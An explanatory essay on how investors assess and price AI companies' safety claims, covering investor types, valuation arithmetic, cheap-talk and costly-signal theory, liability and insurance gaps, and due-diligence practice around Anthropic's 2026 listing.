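# How investors assess and price the safety claims of AI companies

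## Safety claims, investors and how a price is set

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable AI systems, spend enormous sums on computing power, and much of that money comes from investors. The companies tell those investors, as they tell customers and governments, that they develop AI carefully. A safety claim is a company's statement about how it tests, aligns, secures or governs its AI, or about what it will refuse to do. (To align a model is to train it to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

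If careful AI companies can raise money more cheaply, competition pushes the others to be careful too. But if investors pay just as much for well-written safety claims, companies will compete to write better claims. Fund managers have faced the same problem in ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance criteria into account. It became pressing for AI in November 2026, when Anthropic, whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI, first sold shares to the public.

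### Four kinds of safety claim

Test results are the easiest safety claims to check. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. An outsider with access to both models can send them such requests and count the refusals. But the figure came from OpenAI's internal tests, and a different set of requests might give a different number. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

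In the same announcement, OpenAI described its testing process, saying that more than 50 outside experts had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. Outsiders cannot rerun that process. To check the claim, an investor would need to see what the experts reported and what the company changed in response, and developers share such records only under private contracts. Even with those records, the investor would have to take much on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Investors can therefore check a process claim only in part today, and only with the company's cooperation.

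A third kind of claim is a promise about future conduct. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form that many of these promises take, in which a company commits to putting certain protections in place if a certain situation arises. A developer might promise, for example, that if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until specified safeguards work. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a fairly detailed framework of this sort. An investor can judge now how precise the promise is, but will learn whether the company keeps it only once the condition arrives, probably with a rival close behind and a lot of revenue at stake. If the framework is voluntary, the company can also rewrite it before then.

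Finally, there are control structures, the rules about who can overrule whom. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares, describes an unusual one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anyone can confirm that this structure exists by reading the rules, but no filing can show whether the trustees would replace directors to stop a profitable release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely and often critically, also concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

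### Who invests, and what they can see

Venture funds buy stakes in private companies and hope to sell them later at a profit. Four investment firms, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in May 2026. Such investors negotiate in private and can ask for documents that the public never sees. Much of their influence comes from their contracts, which are mostly about money. Gornall and Strebulaev, in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, read the legal filings of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that 32% had given recent investors the right to collect their money before all other investors, 24% had given them a veto over a stock-market listing at a lower price, and 14% had guaranteed them a return if the company listed. None of these terms gives an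 investor a say in whether a model is ready for release.

Strategic investors, which invest partly for commercial reasons such as selling computing power to the company they fund, probably see more of that company's information than other investors do. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on confidential documents about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals that Amazon and Google made with Anthropic. Depending on the deal, the cloud company could receive data on how models performed, financial figures and advance notice of important decisions, and could place its own engineers inside the AI developer. The cloud companies had less formal power. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in 2024, while Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. This pattern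 has continued. Anthropic (2026) reported that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering.

Cloud companies that invest in AI developers also have mixed motives. FTC staff found that the deals they examined required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. An investor who gets much of the money back as sales can accept a price or a risk that a purely financial investor would refuse.

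Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings. Two of them, Singapore's GIC and Temasek, joined Anthropic's May 2026 round, GIC as a co-lead and Temasek as a significant investor, according to TechNode Global. A fund that co-leads a private round can negotiate much as a venture fund does. Pension funds, which invest workers' retirement money, often buy in later, at the public offering. The SEC staff's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on public offerings lists them among the large clients who usually receive most of the shares. Index funds buy whatever their index contains, without judging the company. ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) notes that one fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index holds roughly $457 billion. If Anthropic joins the index, that fund will buy the shares whatever its managers think of the trust.

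Retail buyers are ordinary people who invest through a broker. They see what the company publishes, which means the prospectus (the main part of the S-1) and, in Anthropic's case, a founders' letter and an eleven-chapter video. One chapter is titled "Frontier and safety research". Retail buyers have votes, but too few to outweigh the founders. Anthropic expected up to 20% of the offering to go to them, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to ABC News. This could affect the price. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who calls retail money "less sensitive to price".

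### How investors arrive at a price

In the May 2026 round, for example, investors put in $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. This is the value of the whole company implied by the round's share price, including the new money. So the investors valued the company at $900 billion before their investment, and their $65 billion bought about 6.7% of the $965 billion total.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had just passed $47 billion. Dividing the valuation by that figure gives a revenue multiple of about 20. Investors use multiples to compare companies of different sizes, and a multiple as high as 20 makes sense only if they expect revenue to grow a lot.

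To turn that expected growth into a price today, an investor needs a discount rate, the yearly return she requires for waiting and for bearing risk. Suppose she expects the company to be worth $2.5 trillion in ten years and to pay out nothing before then. At a discount rate of 10%, she divides by 1.1 ten times and gets $964 billion, almost exactly the price of the round. If she thinks the company is riskier and requires 12%, she gets only $805 billion. The $159 billion difference gives some idea of what a believable safety claim might be worth if it convinced investors that the company was less risky.

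Reported valuations of private companies can be too high because they treat every share as if it were as valuable as the newest ones, which often carry the protections described above. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, priced each class of share separately and found that the reported valuations of unicorns averaged 48% above fair value. Most of those unicorns were far smaller than today's AI companies, so the percentage may be different for AI companies, but their reported valuations have the same problem.

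In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. Investment banks called underwriters ask large clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, then recommend a price to the company, which makes the final decision. The SEC staff call this price "a negotiated estimate". They stress that their review looks for gaps and unclear passages in the prospectus and does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The review also does not guarantee that what a company writes about its safety work is accurate.

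After the offering, the shares trade every working day, which makes a listed company much easier to study. A private valuation may stay unchanged for months, whatever happens to the company's models, while a share price can move within minutes of an incident.

### What makes a claim informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. Listeners can still learn from such statements in some cases. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, while the employer does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she had the ability for it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the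 employer learns nothing from the claim.

In their example, the employer gains 1 from putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able Sally in the easy job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally is equally likely to be able or less able, the employer gains 1.5 on average from giving her the easy job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one. The employer therefore gives every Sally the easy job, and the able Sally who told the truth loses out.

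An AI company raising money is mostly in this second position, since it would like investors to think it is careful whether or not it is. If investors have only the company's word to go on, they will pay the same for a careful company as for a careless one. But a company has some reason to hold back if it must face the same investors again next year or could be sued for exaggerating. Farrell and Rabin explain that vague claims can keep some meaning when the temptation to exaggerate is limited.

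A company can make its safety claims more credible with a costly signal, an action that a company without the claimed quality would lose too much by copying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts large investments in testing facilities and lasting arrangements for outside verification among the costly signals available in AI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money in hand at $131 billion. A company that rich can buy a testing laboratory whether or not it means to act on the results, so the expense alone is not enough to make the signal informative. Giving outside inspectors permanent access is a better signal, because it does far more harm to a company with something to hide than to one without.

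The same reading of the S-1 contains an example of each sort. As Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's plan for slowing frontier development, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises whatever its rivals do, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Anthropic gives up nothing under the conditional part until its rivals agree. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that even well-meaning developers cannot stay competitive if they adopt better practices and their rivals do not, so it would be unfair to treat the condition as proof of bad faith. For the same reason, a missing signal is weak evidence of carelessness.

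Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer than the work behind it justifies. The word comes from greenwashing, and the essay *Safetywashing* opens with the example of Chevron, an oil company that spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. The butterflies were real, and safety-washing can likewise happen without a false statement or even bad intent. *Safety Washing*, a research paper on language models, applies the term to tests that systematically overstate how safe a model is. Such tests can mislead the company as well as its investors.

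### Three possible answers

Capital markets might reward real safety work, they might reward the marketing of it, or they might reward neither. Each possibility predicts something different.

If markets reward safety work, then of two companies with similar growth and similar claims, the one whose work stands up better to inspection should raise money at a higher price or on easier terms. Its shares should also fall less when an accident at another company frightens investors across the industry. Investors with deep access, such as the cloud companies, should distinguish most sharply between the two.

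Suppose instead that investors reward marketing. A company's price should then rise when it announces safety work, whether or not it has done the work, and should not rise for improvements it doesn't publicize. Investors who know the least about the work should pay the most for the claims. If an audit or a leak shows that the company did less than it claimed, the price should fall, because investors had paid for work that was not done.

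If markets reward neither, then revenue, growth and computing power should explain prices, and safety news should affect them only through the direct cost of fines, repairs and lost customers. Under this answer, investors could also mark a company down for its safety commitments. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, raised the possibility that some investors would value Anthropic's shares lower because of its legal duty to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be odd if the company expected investors to reward that willingness. This is one critic's reading, and lawyers' caution could also explain the wording.

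Telling the first two answers apart requires a measure of safety work that does not depend on what companies say about it, and such measures are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rest on public information. A rating based on public information partly measures how much a company publishes, so a link between good ratings and high prices could mean either that the market rewards safety work or that it rewards publicity.

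A high valuation by itself fits all three answers. An investor who trusts Anthropic's safety claims might expect the company to be worth $2.5 trillion in ten years and require a return of 10% a year. Another might dismiss the claims and require 12% for the added risk, but expect $3 trillion because the business is growing so fast. Discounted to today, both forecasts come to about $965 billion, so no one could tell from the price alone which investor set it.

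Comparing companies at a single moment does not help much either. In June 2026 Axios counted three American companies that could list that year at more than $1 trillion, and discussed Anthropic alongside OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The three have quite different safety claims and control structures. Axios also expected most large investors to spread their money across the big AI companies, and an investor who buys them all does not need to decide whose safety claims are true.

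## How safety work can raise or lower a company's value

An investor who believes a company's safety claim still has to decide how the safety work affects the company's value. Safety work can increase cash flow by winning customers and preventing lawsuits, and it can help the company survive long enough to earn that cash. But testing takes time, staff and computing power, and a careful company sometimes turns business away.

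### What customers pay for

Businesses use AI models for work such as writing software and answering customers, so a model's mistakes cost them money. For *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* (2025), Perspective AI asked 43 business buyers whether they would accept 10% less accuracy for 20% faster integration, and 32 refused. The software company Kong (2025) commissioned a survey in which 31% of respondents named security and data privacy compliance as their top factor in choosing a provider. Both surveys come from companies with products to sell, and they record what buyers say they want, which may differ from what they pay for.

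Data on what customers use points more towards capability. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies for *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* and found that coding accounted for a large part of Anthropic's growing share of their spending. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* adds that 75% of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then among its most capable models. Accuracy did matter to these buyers. Of the respondents, 54% said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI, and they gave greater trust through accuracy as one reason.

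Business customers probably pay for reliability, which overlaps with safety. A bank benefits when a model invents fewer facts or better protects the bank's data, but it gains almost nothing directly when the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. None of these surveys measures a safety premium, because none compares the prices of equally capable models that differ in safety.

### Who keeps the gain from a safer model

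Even when a safer model saves customers money, the developer profits only if it can charge them more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out when it can, using a mathematical model with one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its technology. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of the model, only the agencies bear the cost of such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation.

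The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to give its AI. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. Each firm's cost per unit, before the fee, is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable safety cost, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that avoidable cost. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the provider's data less effective than the firm's own, since the firm can collect data that fits its task. But the provider's data helps every firm at once.

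Each firm has a target level of safety, at which a little more training would cost as much as it saved. If the provider does more training, the firms reduce theirs by the same effective amount, so total safety rises only once the provider's training alone exceeds the firms' target.

The provider and each firm split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power. The provider has already paid for its safety training by then and can recover the money only through its share of the gain. For example, ten firms might each have to spend $1 million on training that the provider could do for all of them for $6 million. This would save the firms $10 million, but with equal bargaining power and flat subscription fees, the provider's income would rise by only $5 million, so it wouldn't do the training. Everyone would be better off if the firms jointly paid the provider $7 million for it,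 but they bargain one at a time. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, it captures even less of the gain and invests less.

Part of what a travel agency gains by being safer comes from taking its rivals' customers, so competition generally pushes agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

Tsoy also considers what would happen if a regulator moved part of the firms' existing liability to the provider. The provider would raise its fees to cover the expense, and safety investment would stay the same. Competition between providers would also lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as customers could not switch too easily.

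The results are theoretical, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Accidents in Tsoy's model are small errors that become steadily rarer with more training. This reasonably describes bad advice from a chatbot, but not an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic. For everyday errors, the result gives investors a reason to expect that a developer will keep only part of what its safety work saves its customers.

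### Lawsuits, market access and hiring

Preventing lawsuits adds some value, although ordinary lawsuits cost little compared with the valuations of the largest AI companies. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, though copyright is mostly separate from safety. The settlement is about 3% of the $47 billion run-rate revenue Anthropic reported in May 2026, and less than 0.2% of its valuation that month. An accident that led a court or government to shut down the company's main product would do far more damage.

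Safety work may also open new markets. CSIS notes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. If better testing persuades an insurer to cover an AI product, its developer can sell to customers who would otherwise have to refuse it. In heavily regulated industries such as medicine and banking, test records could also help satisfy regulators.

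The effect of safety work on recruitment is harder to value. Some AI researchers care a lot about safety and might turn down a better-paid job at a company they consider reckless. A developer that attracts them saves on pay and may also build better models. But researchers also choose employers for their colleagues, computing power and shares, so it is hard to tell how much of a company's hiring success comes from its safety work.

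### What delay and refusal cost

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its tests show that more work is needed. It adds that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Those customers have alternatives, since 81% of companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing at least three families of models, as eWEEK reports, though Andreessen Horowitz also found that switching was becoming more expensive.

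Delaying a model could cost AI developers more if they increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Mowshowitz interprets this as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Under such a plan, a three-month delay to one model could also delay all its successors.

A company that refuses a contract on safety grounds can also lose other business. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

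Research is the most predictable expense. It includes safety researchers' salaries and computing power that the company could otherwise sell to customers or use to train a stronger model.

### Weighing survival against delay

A simple formula puts survival and delay on the same scale:

value = cash flow / (r + h − g)

The cash flow is next year's, r is the discount rate, and g is the cash flow's growth rate. h is the yearly chance of a failure that ends the company and leaves shareholders with nothing. It is added to r because a payment that might never come is worth less, just as a late payment is.

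With a discount rate of 12%, growth of 3% and a failure risk of 1% a year, the denominator (discount rate minus growth plus failure risk) is 10%, so the company is worth 10 times next year's cash flow. If safety work cuts the failure risk to 0.5%, the denominator falls to 9.5% and the company is worth about 10.5 times its cash flow, or about 5% more. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is about $50 billion.

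If the safety work delays all future cash flows by three months, they are worth 2.8% less today at a discount rate of 12% a year. The small chance that the company fails during the wait raises the loss to 2.9%, or about $30 billion, so shareholders still gain about 2%. But if a rival used those three months to take 2% of the company's future cash flow for good, almost all of that gain would be gone. Two three-month delays would cost more than the safety work is worth.

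The formula is exact only if cash arrives continuously and grows at the same rate forever. With one payment a year, the gain from cutting the failure risk is closer to 6%. The example also assumes that the risk is the same every year, and that safety work changes neither growth nor the return investors require. If safety work slowed growth by half a percentage point, the value would fall by about 5%, roughly as much as the safety work adds.

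The formula does not work for a company growing faster than investors' required return, as the leading AI developers are, so an analyst has to forecast the years of fast growth separately. Survival can matter more for such a company. If a company will pay out nothing for ten years and then follow the pattern above, halving its failure risk raises its value today by about 11%, because it is also more likely to reach the tenth year.

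The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe h. A yearly risk of 1% means one failure a century on average, and 0.5% means one every two centuries. The leading AI developers are far too young for investors to tell from their records which number is right, so investors have to judge how careful a company is from what it does.

### When a commitment separates careful from careless companies

Two hypothetical AI companies are each worth about $1 trillion. The careful one has a failure risk of 0.5% a year and the careless one 1%, so investors who could tell them apart would pay about $50 billion more for the careful one. Both say they are careful. Each can also sign a binding agreement that lets outside inspectors hold back any model that fails their tests. Each failed test delays the model by three months and costs the company $30 billion. The careful company expects to fail 10% of the tests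 and the careless one 60%.

If the agreement covers a single release, the careless company expects to lose 60% of $30 billion, or $18 billion. It gains $50 billion if investors believe it is careful, so it signs, and investors can't tell from its signature whether it is careful. Over four releases, its expected loss rises to $72 billion, which exceeds the gain, so it doesn't sign. The careful company expects to lose only $12 billion over four releases, so it still signs.

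| Agreement | Expected cost to the careful company | Expected cost to the careless company | Who signs for a $50 billion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | $3 billion | $18 billion | Both |
| Four releases | $12 billion | $72 billion | Only the careful company |
| Four releases, with an even chance of escaping each delay | $6 billion | $36 billion | Both |
| Twenty releases | $60 billion | $360 billion | Neither |

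The agreement therefore has to last long enough to deter the careless company, but not so long that it deters the careful one too. It must also still bind the company when a delay becomes expensive, because a careless company that expects to get out of half the delays can afford to sign. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The inspectors' tests matter just as much. If both companies failed them equally often, investors could not use the agreement to tell the two apart, however long it lasted.

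Refusing a contract is different because a $20 billion contract is worth the same to both companies. Either would give it up for a $50 billion reward. If the contract were worth $60 billion, only a company whose leaders had reasons besides money would refuse it. An expensive refusal can therefore show what a company's leaders value, but it is weak evidence of how well they test their models.

### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

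So far, only failures that hurt the company count. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This limits how far harm can lower the share price.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its products have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Even if the courts made the company pay everything it had, its shareholders would lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safety measure that removed the danger for $3 billion a year would leave society better off by an expected $7 billion a year, but the shareholders worse off by $2 billion.

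Some smaller harms never appear in the company's accounts, because the victims have no contract with it and no easy way to sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers the risks of AI to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti and Oxfam keep a register of harms from AI in general, including those to a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. Chakravorti also thinks some of these harms will eventually affect shareholders. For example, if customers discover how much work it takes to check an AI's output, they may decide that it saves them less than they thought.

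As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives its directors a reason to spend the $3 billion, but investors have no reason to pay more for the shares because of it, and they might pay less if they expected such spending.

Most large investors own shares in many industries. A pension fund that invests in an AI company, for example, also owns shares in the banks, airlines and shops that an AI disaster would hurt, so it arguably should want the AI company to be careful.

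Suppose that after the AI company has paid out its $1 trillion, 40% of the remaining $9 trillion in harm falls on other listed companies. Investors who own the whole stock market then lose $4.6 trillion, and their expected loss is $4.6 billion a year. This is less than half the total expected harm, but enough to make the $3 billion safety measure worthwhile for them. Diversified investors also have less to fear from a delay, because they probably own shares in any rival that gains the company's customers.

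But this concern hardly affects the price of the AI company's shares. A fund cannot make a disaster less likely by refusing to buy a few shares, so it will still buy them if they look like good value. It might demand a slightly higher return because the shares would collapse at the same time as its other investments. That higher return compensates the fund only for the risk to its AI shares, not for the damage to everything else.

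Diversified ownership gives investors a reason to want an AI company to be safer, but much less power to make it more careful. They would have to use their votes or persuade its managers, and at Anthropic the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Diversified investors also own chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when AI development moves quickly.

### Why extinction does not lower a share price

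Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. An investor can take these warnings completely seriously and still pay the full price for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Investors value a share by comparing it with other uses of their money. Human extinction would make an Anthropic share worthless, along with a rival's share, a government bond and cash in the bank. Fear of extinction therefore gives investors no reason to sell one of these assets and buy another. They also cannot profit from betting on extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

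People who expected the world to end might save less and spend more now, which could push up interest rates and lower the price of every long-term investment. But this would hurt a bakery chain much as it would hurt the AI company that created the danger. And if one AI company made extinction less likely, its rivals' shareholders would benefit too, so investors would have no reason to pay extra for its shares in particular.

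Securities law has a similar gap because its rules on warning investors assume that the worst outcome is a financial loss, as the website The State of AI points out.

### Insurance as a price of AI risk

Insurers might supply the missing price for disasters that markets would survive. An insurer that sells $100 million of cover for $2 million a year presumably expects to pay out less than that on average. If it sold the same cover to a more careful company for $1 million a year, investors would have an outside estimate of how much the extra care reduced the risk. The insurer would also have its own money at stake, unlike most people who rate AI companies.

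Insurers have mostly not set such prices. Many business policies did not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers were still silent about it in September 2026. This silence could lead to disputes over who pays. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers that have addressed AI exclude it more often than they cover it.

In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for injuries, property damage and some other harms involving generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the definition covers trained systems that can create content such as text, images or code. This includes most of what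 the leading AI companies sell.

It is not yet clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expects insurers to adopt them quickly, but Carrier Management (2026) cautions that we may not know how widely they are used until policies come up for renewal. Some insurers may also get permission and not use it. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI and then said it had no plans to do so, according to Futurism.

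Insurers could charge more instead of refusing cover, but they have little to base a price on. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the core problem. A shared failure may also cause many losses at once, which an expert who spoke to Insurance Times called "a portfolio-level event". An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, would pay about $100 million in an average year. If the claims are independent, it would very rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the customers rely on the same AI model, and a failure would hit them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

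Several start-ups are competing to help price AI risk and offer dedicated cover. Trout, who works for one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Another, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could learn which models cause the most trouble and charge accordingly, and investors could learn from its prices. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. According to Semafor, insurers lost heavily on it in the 2010s before they raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better risk models.

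These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI. The companies that build the most capable models need much more cover and have struggled to get it. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Investors would then bear the risk that an insurer would otherwise take on, whether or not they had priced it.

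Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic tells investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The company also warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance did not pay the whole copyright settlement.

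An insurer may refuse a risk because it is large, because it is hard to estimate, or because many customers could claim at once. The refusal doesn't show which of these reasons applies, so it doesn't mean that insurers think a catastrophe is likely. It also applies to careful and careless developers alike, so it doesn't help investors tell them apart.

Catastrophe bonds could help measure how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Buyers of these bonds earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use them for extreme weather, and AI Frontiers notes that some writers have proposed them for AI. If buyers demanded 3 percentage points of extra interest on a bond that would become worthless after an AI disaster, they would be estimating the chance of that disaster at no more than about 3% a year. A bond tied to accidents at one particular developer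 would come closer to pricing that developer's safety work.

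## Due diligence before a private investment

Insurers and bond buyers do not yet price a developer's safety work, so investors who care about it have to check it themselves. Their best chance is during due diligence, the checks investors make before a private investment, while the company still wants their money. They spend most of that effort on whether the product works and sells, and the most sought-after AI companies can give them very little time to investigate.

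### From the first call to signed terms

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a guide from the University of Tennessee, begins with a 15-minute call. The investor asks what the profit margin on AI revenue is and what the three biggest customers use the product for every day. She also asks for a live demonstration using her own inputs. She could try some harmful requests during the demonstration, but this would be a weak test. If a model complies with one harmful request in 200, an investor who tries 20 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

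If the call goes well, the investor sends a written questionnaire. It can cover which safety tests the company ran, who can stop a release and what has gone wrong. She can compare the answers with the company's published test reports and policies, but must take its word for anything unpublished. Written answers are still useful, because her lawyers can later copy them into the contract.

The investor may then hire a technical adviser to examine the product. UT Ventures recommends asking for server logs, since some supposed AI companies have secretly relied on human labour. The adviser can check a safety claim by rerunning some of the company's tests and reading the model's answers. But the adviser will probably get only the finished product, and so can't see how the model behaves without its safeguards or how many earlier versions failed.

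The company also opens a document room, usually an online folder of confidential files, where the investor can check safety claims against incident logs, board minutes and reports from outside testers. Minutes showing that the board delayed a release after a bad test are much better evidence than a policy promising that it would. But the company chooses the files, and the investor may never learn of a worrying result if nobody wrote it down or someone left the report out.

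Customers can tell the investor how often the product makes mistakes and how the company responds. They know little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because they have had no reason to find out. The company usually suggests which customers to call, so a careful investor also looks for former customers.

For legal due diligence, *Optimizing AI Investments* (Dorment, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the law firm Willkie, advises investors to check that a company had the right to use its training data and that its contracts with data suppliers match its promises to customers. It also suggests asking whether the company has a specific AI policy. Lawyers can confirm that such a policy exists, but they would have to interview staff to learn whether anyone follows it.

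The lawyers then negotiate warranties, which are statements of fact in the contract that let the investor claim compensation if they turn out to be false. A good warranty is specific, such as "The company has given the investor every report it received from outside testers of this model." This one also discourages the company from leaving reports out of the document room. "Our models are safe" would be a poor warranty, because the two sides could argue for years about what "safe" means. Even a good warranty gives limited protection, because the investor would be claiming money from a company she partly owns, and the company might have no money left after a disaster.

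Some investors also put promises about future safety work into the terms. Signatories of Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* may write those commitments into their final agreements. Radical Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI, asks companies to commit to developing responsible AI guidelines with its help, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024). The commitment gives Radical a reason to raise the subject later, but it doesn't set a standard the company has to meet.

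Finally, the contract gives the investor rights to information after she has paid, typically accounts and budgets. If she wants to follow the safety work, she has to negotiate for more, such as prompt notice of serious incidents and the test reports for each new model. Otherwise, much of what she learned during due diligence will be out of date when the company releases its next model.

### What investor guides ask about safety

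UT Ventures lists 81 due diligence questions. About 35 ask whether the AI works, what technology it is built on or whether it sells. Only about eight concern harm or the behaviour of AI agents, such as whether the company can reverse an agent's mistaken transaction. These counts are approximate because some questions fit more than one category.

Four of the six focus areas in the Willkie guidance cover data, ownership, contracts and privacy. The other two, regulation and governance, touch on harm, mainly through laws on high-risk uses such as hiring and through the company's own list of prohibited uses.

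Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of technology founders and investors, came closer to asking for evidence of safety in a protocol it published in November 2023. The protocol's five steps are to get the whole company's support, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products, be transparent, and keep improving. More than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations signed it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* predicts that investors who signed will look for detailed testing plans and for red-teaming, in which people attack a product to find its weaknesses.

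The coalition described the planned protocol as an "accountability mechanism" in Responsible Innovation Labs' *Responsible AI Coalition*, but the commitments are voluntary, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI* reports that the first 35 venture firms promised to consider the protocol during due diligence. A firm can therefore keep its promise and still invest in a start-up that it finds has done no testing.

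The World Economic Forum's playbook has seven questions that a pension fund or other large investor can ask the managers who invest its money, including whether they understand AI well enough. The questions assess the manager, who still has to work out what to ask the AI company.

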